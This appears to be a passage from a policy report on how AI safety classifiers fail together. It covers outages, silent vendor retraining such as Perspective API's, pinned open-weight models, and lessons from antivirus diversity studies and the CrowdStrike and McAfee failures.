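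The share of harmful messages can rise during an outage, because vendors announce outages on public status pages that misusers can read. If the share rose from 0.1% to 1%, the break-even ratio would fall from 999 to 99. A deployer might therefore fail open for the first few minutes, then fail closed if the outage continues. Blocking is also more disruptive for some services than others. A site that checks comments before publishing them can hold them for an hour with little disruption, but a person waiting for a chatbot's answer will probably leave.

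During an outage, a deployer can't easily apply the sensible rule of failing closed for weapons and open for insults, because it has lost the classifier that tells them apart. It can still set different rules for different products. A chatbot that takes pizza orders can fail open, while an assistant for chemists might fail closed.

A weaker backup classifier often works better than both options. The table adds one to the earlier example, in which the outage lasts for all one million messages. The backup is a small model that runs on the deployer's own machines, misses 20% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones.

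| | Harmful messages that get through | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 50 | 19,980 |
| Fail open | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 999,000 |
| Weaker backup | 200 | 49,950 |

The backup's error rates are invented, but a backup can be much worse than the main classifier and still be useful for a few hours. Some of the models that Stepanov and Smechov built are small enough to run cheaply as a backup. An old copy of the main classifier would also work if the vendor allows downloads, and would be the closest equivalent to Cloudflare's "fail stale".

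The choice between failing open and failing closed also affects whether vendor diversity across the market helps. Suppose four services each lose their classifier 0.5% of the time. The outages happen together if the services share a vendor, but at unrelated times if they use four independent vendors.

| | One shared vendor | Four independent vendors |
|---|---|---|
| All fail open: at least one service is unfiltered | 0.5% of the time | 2.0% of the time |
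| All fail closed: no service is available | 0.5% of the time | less than a billionth of the time |

When deployers use different vendors, a misuser who needs only one unfiltered service gets four times as many opportunities, but ordinary users can almost always find a working service. Spreading deployers across vendors therefore looks much more attractive if the deployers fail closed.

### Outages of safety classifiers

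Safety classifiers themselves have had smaller outages. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage of about 36 hours on November 1 and 2, 2025, during which customers may have received more errors than usual. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) records another incident, on April 23, 2026, which lasted a little over an hour. OpenAI ended it by adding capacity. OpenAI probably could not know how many messages went unchecked in either case, because that depends on each deployer's code.

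Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps checks messages on their way to a customer's AI application. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reports that the product's detection of unsafe topics failed intermittently, starting on October 27, 2026. Deployers can miss intermittent failures because a quick test may succeed. This event was much smaller than the November outage, and nothing suggests that it caused serious harm. But it affected the part of the product that screens for harmful content, so customers could all have had gaps in their screening at once.

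The classifier and the language model can also go down together. On April 9, 2025, OpenAI's moderation service and its image generator both had increased errors for about 50 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025). For a deployer that uses both, a joint failure is safer than losing the classifier alone, because a generator that is down produces nothing to filter. Buying the classifier and the language model from different companies removes some shared blind spots, but makes it more likely that the model will be running while the classifier is down.

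### Backups that share something underneath

Two classifiers from different companies may still depend on the same data center or cloud region. In October 2025, an outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region, which hosts many other companies' services, lasted about 14 and a half hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automated system that updates DynamoDB's network addresses. DynamoDB is a database that customers and many of Amazon's own services use, and software has to look up its address to reach it. One program writes plans for the addresses, and three copies of a second program apply them from separate sites. On the night of October 19, one copy was unusually slow. While it was still applying an old plan, another copy applied a newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with the old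 one, which the clean-up deleted. This left DynamoDB's main address for the region empty, and the automation couldn't repair it.

Amazon had three copies so that the system would survive if one failed. But all three did the same job on the same records, and the fault came from how two of them interacted. Running three copies of one safety classifier likewise protects a deployer against a broken machine but not against a flaw in the software.

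Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then other systems had stopped working properly. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had a backlog it couldn't clear. Customers' existing servers kept running, but attempts to start new ones failed for hours. A deployer that plans to start a second classifier only when the first fails may therefore be unable to start it. A backup that is already running would be safer, though the deployer pays for it all year.

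The backup plan for Amazon's support site failed during the outage. The site moved to another region as designed, and it was set to bypass one account-checking system if that system didn't respond. But the system returned invalid data, and the site blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. As with Cloudflare's scores of zero, a rule for missing responses doesn't help with wrong ones. Deployers of safety classifiers can guard against this by sending a few test messages with known answers every minute or so. If a plainly harmful one comes back as safe, the deployer should treat the classifier as down.

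Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that the outage cost US companies between $500 million and $650 million, and that about 30% of the roughly 7,000 online services it monitors had some disruption. Parametrix sells insurance that pays out after cloud outages, and the same page argues that ordinary cyber insurance would leave most affected companies uncompensated. Recamara's *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M* reports that CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, probably near the low end. CyberCube also estimated that the outage affected about 70,000 organizations.

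The estimates measure different things, since many losses are uninsured, and each company has a commercial interest in its conclusion. High losses help sell Parametrix's policies, while CyberCube's conclusion that insurers can absorb such events will please its customers. Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of a safety classifier outage, because both mostly cover business lost when services stop, which resembles the cost of failing closed. If products failed open, much of the harm would fall on people who have no claim under the deployer's insurance policy.

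### The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are in UTC and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

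| Service | Started | Ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | by 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:00 | Outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | about 14:43 | fix at about 15:17, then further errors | A routing error |

The companies have not identified a common cause. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's public service history lists no incident that day. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare reported no broad outage that would explain the failures. Info-Tech's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* concludes that the evidence so far points to separate outages that overlapped.

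The outages may have been connected. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. The Memphis outage might therefore have affected Claude, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) found it unclear which partners had problems, and Anthropic also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some people on X suggested that Grok and Claude users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI attributed the problem to a routing error.

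The September 3 outages could plausibly have overlapped by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. If their outages were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 90 days × 0.36% × 0.6%, which is about three minutes. The overlap on September 3 was at least 34 minutes, but outages come in blocks, so most quarters would have no overlap and a few would have a long one. If each service's downtime came in ten separate incidents, one from each would overlap by chance roughly every two and a half years. Three services failing together would be rarer. Outages may also cluster in American working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes, which would make chance overlaps more likely.

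This uncertainty is itself a problem for deployers. Anyone who used Claude as a backup for Grok could not have told from the companies' public pages whether both depended on the same building. Deployers who use safety classifiers that run as online services face the same problem. They can ask each vendor where its classifier runs and who supplies the servers, but the vendor may rent from a company that rents from another, and the arrangements change.

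Even vendors that share nothing can fail one after another if customers move between them. Suppose four vendors each handle a quarter of all checks, and one goes down. If its customers switch evenly to the other three, each gets a third more traffic. A vendor with only 20% spare capacity would be overloaded, and its customers would lose their classifier too. Nobody has documented such a chain for safety classifiers, but the April 2026 incident at OpenAI, which ended when the company added capacity, suggests that these services can run short of capacity. A local backup avoids this problem because no other deployer uses it.

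### When the vendor changes the model

Deployers eventually notice an outage, but they may not notice a change in the model. The clearest case is Perspective API, a free service that scores how "toxic" a text is, meaning roughly how likely it is to drive people out of a conversation by being rude or disrespectful. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers including the *New York Times* used it for reader comments, and AI developers used it to remove toxic text from training data and to grade what their models wrote.

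Jigsaw retrained its Perspective model from time to time without letting users stay on an earlier version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of about 100,000 pieces of web text that its makers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, but the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

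The change was larger at the top of the scale. The benchmark originally included 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, but by 2023 only 5,228 sentences in the whole benchmark scored that high. Every deployer that had set its threshold at 0.75 in 2020 and left it there would have blocked about 79% fewer of these sentences, without changing its own product.

It is hard to say whether this made users less safe. Some of the old scores were clearly wrong. Early versions of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and fixing mistakes like this should lower scores. Retraining also lets a classifier keep up with new slurs. But even if the new model is better, a deployer's threshold that balanced misses against false alarms on the old one may now be too high or too low. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the changes. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates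 but warned that it couldn't announce all of them.

The changes also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a widely used benchmark, had used Perspective to score text written by 37 models, each at the time it joined the benchmark. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in April 2023, the share rated toxic changed for 13 models. Because ranks are relative, this produced 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. Most of the 13 changes were small, and the least toxic models kept roughly their positions. However, HELM had been running for only about six months, so Perspective's scores could shift noticeably in that time.

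Deployers can detect unannounced changes by keeping a fixed set of messages and scoring them with the classifier every day. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks. A few hundred messages should be enough to detect an update, since an unchanged classifier should give the same text almost the same score each time. Finding out whether the new version is better takes more work, because people have to label the messages and the set has to cover the kinds of harm the deployer cares about.

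An update can also cause an outage. In *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported sudden errors and unexpected usage limits when the company introduced a new moderation model. One user had problems with both the new and older models, so staying on the older one would not have avoided them.

### When the vendor stops

Jigsaw will shut down its Perspective classifier on December 31, 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw won't help customers move to another service, and it accepted requests for access or higher limits only until February 2026. Customers had at least ten months to find a replacement, far more warning than an outage gives, but those who miss the notice will have a broken classifier on January 1.

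Perspective was always free, which helped it spread and made it hard to compete with, but also made it depend on one company's willingness to pay for it. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about researchers, who had come to treat Perspective as a standard measure, but it applies equally to deployers. A vendor with paying customers has a reason to keep a classifier running, or at least to sell the business, and a paid contract can require notice and help with switching to another vendor. Some regulated companies, such as banks in the EU, must have a plan for leaving a critical technology supplier.

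Moving to another classifier is easiest while both are running. The deployer can send the same messages to both for a few weeks, look at where the classifiers disagree, and choose a threshold on the new one that gives an acceptable balance of errors. Matching the total number of blocked messages isn't enough, because the two may block different messages. Once the old service closes, no one can score new messages with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so some comparison will remain possible, but a deployer's own traffic may be very different from those texts.

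The closure could also leave the market more concentrated. OpenAI's moderation service is an obvious replacement because it is also free, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that switching to it recreates the same dependence. Its users commonly call it by a name that always refers to the latest model, so the model they get can change. The most used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. A deployer that switches to Detoxify no longer relies on Jigsaw's service, but it keeps much of Jigsaw's idea of what counts as toxic and has support for seven languages instead of 18.

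Some of Perspective's mistakes will outlast the service. Researchers used its scores to label training data for other classifiers and then to judge the results. Hartmann and colleagues cite tests in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to miss the Hindi insult, and a benchmark built from the same scores would count the miss as correct. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Abuse placed after a long, polite opening could have got past every deployer that sent whole texts.

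### What pinned open weights solve

A deployer can avoid many of these problems by downloading a classifier and "pinning" it, which means using one exact version until the deployer decides to change. The vendor's outages, silent retraining or closure then don't affect the deployer's copy. The deployer can test a new version on its own messages before switching and go back if the results are worse. It can also check an old decision years later by running the same text through the same model. For these reasons, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new research until a better public tool exists.

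Verdicts can change even when the weights are pinned. With gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, a small edit to the deployer's written policy can change many verdicts. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people record versions of these instructions no more carefully than vendors recorded versions of the old models. The deployer also has to keep the same threshold and the same code for reading the model's answer, or at least record when they change.

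A deployer that runs its own copy of the classifier on rented servers is still exposed to the cloud provider's outages, along with many other customers, as Amazon's were in October 2025. Running the classifier on the same servers as the rest of the product adds little new risk, because an outage will usually stop both. But the deployer becomes responsible for keeping the classifier running, and a small company may well have more downtime than OpenAI or Microsoft.

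A pinned model also doesn't improve, so a pinned copy of WildGuard will always be weak on written-out reasoning. Attackers can download the same weights and try millions of wordings in private, where no vendor can notice or ban them. Deployers that pin the same version still share the same weaknesses.

Fixes are slow to reach deployers who run their own pinned copies of a classifier. Suppose somebody publishes a wording that gets past the classifier, and the vendor releases a fix three days later. If 100 deployers use the vendor's online service, their total exposure is 300 deployer-days. If they all run their own copies, and half update after a month and half after six months, the total is 10,500 deployer-days, or 35 times as much. These delays are invented, but updating does take time, because somebody at each deployer has to notice the new version, test it and install it, and many will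 have more urgent work. If the vendor abandons the product, as happened with LLM Guard, there may be no fix.

One advantage of slow updating is that a defective update reaches only the deployers that have installed it, and the rest can wait until someone else finds the problem. Vendors that run their own classifiers could offer much of this protection by keeping each version available for, say, six months after replacing it and announcing when it will be withdrawn. Deployers could then choose when to switch within that period, though a vendor might have to withdraw a version with a serious flaw sooner.

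## What does antivirus software show about shared defences?

Antivirus software is probably the closest precedent for safety classifiers, and many organizations have long relied on the same few vendors for it. In July 2024, a defective update from one of them, CrowdStrike, crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Researchers have also studied shared misses, where several detectors fail to catch the same threat, far more thoroughly for antivirus engines than for safety classifiers.

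### How close is the comparison?

Antivirus software and safety classifiers both classify inputs from people trying to get past them. Because attackers keep changing their methods, vendors update constantly and have little time to test each update. Both products also screen legitimate use, so a false alarm can stop a program from running or a chatbot from answering.

One big difference is that many antivirus products run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. A safety classifier usually runs as a separate program or on the vendor's servers. If it breaks, the deployer can often bypass it by changing a setting.

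Malware also spreads as copies, so a vendor that has seen a malicious file once can often recognize it again, whereas people can word a harmful request in many ways. The better antivirus engines in the studies below missed less than 1% of the samples, while the six safety classifiers compared earlier on Waibl and colleagues' prompts missed between 5% and 47%. The antivirus percentages don't apply to safety classifiers, though the patterns behind them might. Finally, what counts as a harmful message depends partly on the deployer's policy, whereas a file is classed as malware mostly for what it does. When two safety classifiers disagree, it's therefore less certain that one of them is wrong than when two antivirus engines do.

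### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. CrowdStrike tests new versions of the sensor at length, but it sends out small files of detection rules quickly in response to new attacks. One of these files caused the failure. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) points out that the rules are separate from the sensor's AI models, so this was a failure of ordinary software.

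In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to catch attacks that misuse named pipes, channels through which programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm in the first few releases because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing input. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field.

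CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the time of the faulty release as 04:09 UTC on July 19. The released file added two rules, one of which checked for a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the file because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 fields. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address and crashed. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

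CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't run long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Stempel reported for Reuters that more than 8 million computers crashed, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines and other organizations that many people depend on. About 99% of the sensors were back online after ten days.

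Cloudflare's bot classifier failed in much the same way 16 months later, when a data file exceeded a limit in the software that read it. In both cases, earlier updates had succeeded without running the faulty code, so they were poor evidence that the next one would be safe.

Outside testing didn't catch the fault either. Each new version of the sensor has to pass Microsoft's certification tests, which CrowdStrike runs with the latest rule files at the time. Those tests couldn't cover a rule that CrowdStrike wrote months later. Certification of safety classifiers would have the same gap if vendors could change a blocklist, threshold or written policy after certification without retesting.

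Diversity across the market limited the damage, since computers running other companies' products kept working. Running two antivirus products on each computer would not have helped, because the second can't stop the first from crashing the computer and might crash it too. Two safety classifiers avoid this problem if the deployer's code continues with one verdict when the other is missing. But if the code blocks everything unless both classifiers answer, two services that are each down 0.5% of the time, at unrelated times, would stop the product about 1% of the time.

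### Repairs and lawsuits

CrowdStrike now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor and again before the sensor reads them. Its tests try a specific value in every field. New rules go to a small group of computers first and then to larger groups, with a pause after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta Air Lines had complained that the July update reached its computers without its knowledge or consent.

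CrowdStrike still uses the kernel, partly because a sensor that loads early can catch malware that starts before most other programs. In June 2025, Microsoft announced that it would give security companies a test version of Windows features that let their products run outside the kernel. It also began requiring companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates in stages. That requirement applies however many competitors a vendor has, so it's an alternative to rules that try to increase the number of vendors.

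Parametrix, the cloud-outage insurer, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. According to the radio station 2LT, Delta says it lost $550 million and saved $50 million on fuel, and that the outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million passengers. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and said the airline had turned down help.

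Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed the airline to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike was negligent. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge dismissed other claims, including one for product liability. The contract will probably cap any damages, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

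Other disputes are about how customers and insurers should share the losses. A federal judge let Delta's passengers revive some of their claims against the airline (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). United Airlines is suing an insurer over a $5 million share of its losses. United says the seven other insurers involved have paid their shares (Insurance Business, 2026, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*). The insurer replies that third parties have already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

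If CrowdStrike's lawyer is right, the company will pay at most 2% of Delta's $500 million net loss. A vendor with such a contract bears little of the direct cost of a failure, although it can still lose customers. CrowdStrike could still afford to buy other companies, and its purchase of Pangea in 2025 made it a vendor of AI filters.

### What does a second engine add?

Most research on antivirus diversity uses VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through dozens of companies' engines. For *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) collected 1,599 malware samples over 178 days in 2008, using decoy computers set up to attract attacks. They had 32 engines scan each sample daily for about a month and counted a pair of engines as detecting a sample if either one raised an alarm.

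Even the best engine failed 0.027% of checks, counting each sample on each day as one check. Of the 496 possible pairs, 91 missed nothing, but only a third of all pairs did better than the best single engine. Two engines picked at random would therefore usually have done no better than the best one alone.

The quality of the engines also mattered. About half of the pairs drawn from the 14 strongest engines were perfect, compared with 11 of the 84 pairs that combined a strong engine with one of the six weakest. Of the 15 pairs of weak engines, 14 still missed more than 10%, because both engines made so many errors that having different ones was not enough.

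A second engine also helped when an update made the first one worse. Some engines detected a sample one day and missed it later, possibly because the vendor had deleted a rule that caused false alarms. One engine lost detection of 586 of the samples at some point. In one example, two engines kept losing and regaining detection of the same sample, but both missed it on the same day only once. A deployer with two safety classifiers would get similar protection against a bad update, as long as the vendors don't make the same change at the same time.

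*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) extended the analysis to larger groups of engines. It excluded the six weakest engines because no sensible buyer would choose them and including them would have made diversity look more useful. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the exercise with 922 samples from August 2012 and kept the best 35 of 42 engines. The table shows the share of all possible groups that detected every sample.

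| Engines in the group | 2008 samples | 2012 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | under 12% |
| 3 | 52% | under 24% |
| 6 | 94% | over 50% |
| 15 | 100% | about 90% |
| 32 | – | 100% |

For the 2008 samples, adding a third engine doubled the share of perfect groups. Adding an eighth raised it only from 97% to 99%, because there was little room left for improvement.

The gains were smaller in 2012 even though the best single engines had become more accurate, each missing only about one check in 20,000. A single difficult sample, which at its worst got past 31 engines, can explain much of this. If only four of the 35 engines caught it, no more than 22% of pairs could be perfect, however well they did on other samples. The share of perfect groups therefore depends heavily on the few hardest samples. It is useful if one miss would be a disaster, but it is a poor guide to the average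 miss rate.

The fall between 2008 and 2012 also fits the earlier suggestion that as classifiers become more accurate, they have a larger proportion of their remaining misses in common, but two sets of samples from different decoy networks can't establish a trend.

Bishop and colleagues also measured how long each engine took to detect a new sample. Vendors respond at different speeds, so a user of several engines is exposed only until the fastest vendor reacts. Using two safety classifiers could help in the same way. If a new wording gets past both, a fix from either vendor ends the deployer's exposure.

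VirusTotal's versions of antivirus engines differ slightly from the products that customers buy. *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products* (Algaith, Gashi and colleagues, 2016) compared both versions from nine vendors on 3,605 samples. For seven of the vendors, the VirusTotal version detected more. McAfee's full product failed to detect the sample in 4.1% of checks, compared with 1.9% for its VirusTotal version, while AVG's full product missed far less than its VirusTotal version. The diversity figures describe combinations of the VirusTotal versions, so the same brands could work better or worse together on a customer's computer.

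### What about false alarms?

None of the three diversity studies measured false alarms, because every file in them was malware. This is a serious gap if a file is blocked whenever any engine flags it. If each engine wrongly flagged 2% of harmless files, independently of the others, eight engines would together flag about 15% of them, and 15 engines would flag 26%. Real antivirus engines probably have a false alarm rate far below 2%, but that is the rate the earlier examples assumed for safety classifiers.

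A single false alarm from antivirus software can disable many computers. On April 21, 2010, a routine McAfee update wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs, as a virus. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the software removed or isolated the file. Many of these computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, so they couldn't download the correction.

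The McAfee failure is closer than CrowdStrike's to a likely safety classifier failure, because McAfee's software kept running and acted on a false detection. An update to a shared safety classifier could start flagging an ordinary phrase in every product that uses it. A deployer could reduce this risk by adding a second classifier and blocking only what both flag, but it would then let through anything that either one misses. If it blocked whatever either one flagged, the second classifier wouldn't prevent the false blocks.

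Requiring several engines to agree should prevent some false alarms, but a group then needs more engines to catch all the malware. Cukier and colleagues tested groups that counted a file as malware only if two engines, three engines or a majority flagged it. For about 90% of groups to miss nothing, each group needed around 15 engines when one alarm was enough, 21 when two had to agree and 24 when three did. They couldn't measure how many false alarms requiring agreement would prevent.

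Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested antivirus engines on harmless files in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They made 80 versions of two harmless programs using obfuscation tools, which make code hard to read. Malware writers use these tools to avoid detection, but legitimate companies also use them to protect their software from copying. About three-quarters of the 65 engines wrongly flagged at least one of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 harmless programs without obfuscation. Many engines, including some from well-known companies, seem to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware.

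Voting didn't solve this problem, because the engines shared it. Roughly 45 or more engines had to agree for 95% of the flagged files to be real malware, and at that threshold about half of the malware got through. When the harmless files were not obfuscated, a threshold of between two and 15 engines worked well. All 80 obfuscated files came from two programs, so the exact figures may not hold for others. But safety classifiers could share similar shortcuts. If several of them treated any mention of a poison as a request for one, voting would do little to stop a toxicologist's questions from being wrongly flagged.

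### Engines that change together

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues followed 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal. They had the engines rescan every file daily for more than a year, which let them compare both the verdicts and when they changed.

The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. About two-thirds of the changes were part of reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and soon switched back, usually the next day. Most changes coincided with an engine update. A few happened because VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine and some copies received updates before others. A safety classifier could give inconsistent verdicts for the same reason if it runs on many servers or if its vendor updates it in stages.

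Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups whose verdicts were almost identical over time. The largest group contained Bitdefender, ESET, G Data, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and eScan. Any two of these had nearly the same sequence of verdicts on about 98% of the files. Bitdefender sells its engine to other antivirus companies, which probably explains much of the similarity. The second group contained Microsoft's engine, two from McAfee and one from Cyren. The other three groups were pairs. ZoneAlarm and Kaspersky share an engine, and the other two pairs are each under common ownership.

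Matching sequences are better evidence of a shared component than ordinary agreement. Two good engines will agree on most files because both are right, but they're unlikely to change their verdicts on the same files on the same days unless something connects them. In a shorter test on Android apps, the largest group stayed together except for ESET.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for engines that follow others. They counted how often one engine changed its verdict on a file and another made the same change within the next seven days. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often followed many of the other engines, but no engine led all the rest.

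This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. The score is the share of one engine's changes that another engine then matches, and Zhu and colleagues don't adjust it for how often the second engine changes its verdicts. An engine that changes its verdicts often will match others more by chance. AegisLab and F-Secure made the most changes, so some of their apparent following could be chance. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that engines may react to the same outside list of threats at different speeds. On Android apps, the four engines that had seemed to follow others instead seemed to lead them. It would be odd for companies that copied on one system to lead on the other, so shared sources and chance may be better explanations.

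### How much does copying explain?

In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) analysed 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016. They wanted to see whether direct links between engines, such as copying, common ownership and licensing, could explain all the agreement among 93 engines.

They first tabulated the share of files on which each pair of engines gave the same verdict. They then tried to rebuild this table from groups of engines. Each engine has a single strength within a group, and the agreement the group explains between two engines is the product of their strengths. They found the group that explained the most agreement, subtracted that agreement from the table, and repeated this until another group would explain less than 0.1% of the total.

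Sixteen groups explained about 61% of the agreement over the whole period. When Joyce and colleagues analyzed each month separately, the average was 74%, and the monthly figure rose slowly over time. They conclude that direct links explain less of the agreement than the industry had assumed, but they do not identify what causes the rest.

Even the 61% may be too high as an estimate of direct links. All the files came from a collection of malware, so engines that detect most malware will agree even if they have no connection. Suppose every engine independently detects 90% of the files. Any two would agree on 82%, because both detect 81% and both miss 1%. The procedure could fit this whole table with one group, even though no engine had copied another.

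Joyce and colleagues' result is compatible with the groups Zhu and colleagues found, because a few engines can be almost identical while most of the agreement in the industry has other causes. The two studies also found several of the same connections, including those among Bitdefender, Emsisoft and G Data. But neither study measured how often engines make the same mistakes.

Before 2009, several smaller groups contributed about half of the explained agreement, but over the decade one large group came to account for nearly all of it. Joyce and colleagues suggest that companies may have started sharing more information about threats. VirusTotal encourages this by passing on samples that few engines detect. Sharing makes engines more alike, but it can still make users safer. In the earlier example, two classifiers each missed 5% of harmful messages, with an error correlation of 0.3, and 1.7%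 of harmful messages got past both. If sharing examples of attacks cut each miss rate to 3% but raised the correlation to 0.5, 1.5% would get past both. A rule that forced vendors to keep their data separate to preserve diversity could therefore do harm.

Agreement among the engines also changed abruptly at times, for example in the spring of 2011 and from mid-2014 to early 2015, and Joyce and colleagues could not explain why. Two products that look independent one year may not be the next, so a deployer that chose a second vendor because it made different errors would need to check periodically that it still does.

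### Counting engines instead of brands

The 65 engines in Zhu and colleagues' study came from fewer independent sources, but the number depends on how similar two engines must be to count as one. Grouping only nearly identical engines gives 54 groups. A looser cut-off gives 38, because 28 engines fall into one group and the other 37 remain separate. The concentration index used earlier gives more weight to large groups, so if every engine had the same market share, the effective number of suppliers would be about 37 at the strict cut-off and five at the loose one.

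The strict count is probably more relevant to outages and bad updates, because engines have to share a component to fail together in this way. The loose count may overstate the risk of shared misses, since some engines in the large group may still catch files that the others miss.

The daily test that deployers can use to detect silent updates could also reveal which safety classifiers share components. Outsiders would send the same several thousand borderline messages to every commercial service each day and compare when the scores changed. If two vendors' scores repeatedly changed on the same day and for the same messages, they probably use the same underlying model. Nobody would have to label the messages, and the vendors would not have to disclose anything. But the test would find nothing while the shared model stayed unchanged, and it would miss vendors that install the same update at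 different times.

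## Do vendors gain more from missing harm or from blocking too much?

Vendors have reasons to lean either way, and in tests, some current classifiers err mostly by missing harm while others err mostly by blocking harmless content. Research on similar markets suggests that the balance depends on which mistakes the paying customer notices.

### The best threshold

Suppose a classifier's score is the true probability, *p*, that a message is harmful. As in the outage example, *H* is the cost of a miss and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the message through costs *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore better when:

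*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

During an outage, the best available estimate of *p* is the share of all messages that are harmful, and using it gives the earlier rule for failing closed.

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 99. The best threshold is then 1%, meaning the classifier should block any message with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. But if the vendor bears the full loss from a false alarm, through complaints and lost customers, and only 9 of the 99 from a miss, because the rest falls on the deployer and the victims, the vendor's best threshold is 10%. For a message with a 5% chance of being harmful, letting it through causes an average total loss of 4.95, while blocking it causes 0.95. The vendor's own average loss is 0.45 if the message passes and 0.95 if it is blocked, so the vendor does better by letting it through.

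The vendor's choice of threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs it bears, not on its share of the total. A vendor that bore one-eleventh of each cost would still choose 1%. If it bore 9 for a miss but only 0.01 for a false alarm, it would choose about 0.1% and block far more than the public would want.

Deployers also differ in how much of the damage reaches them. The figures below are invented.

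| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
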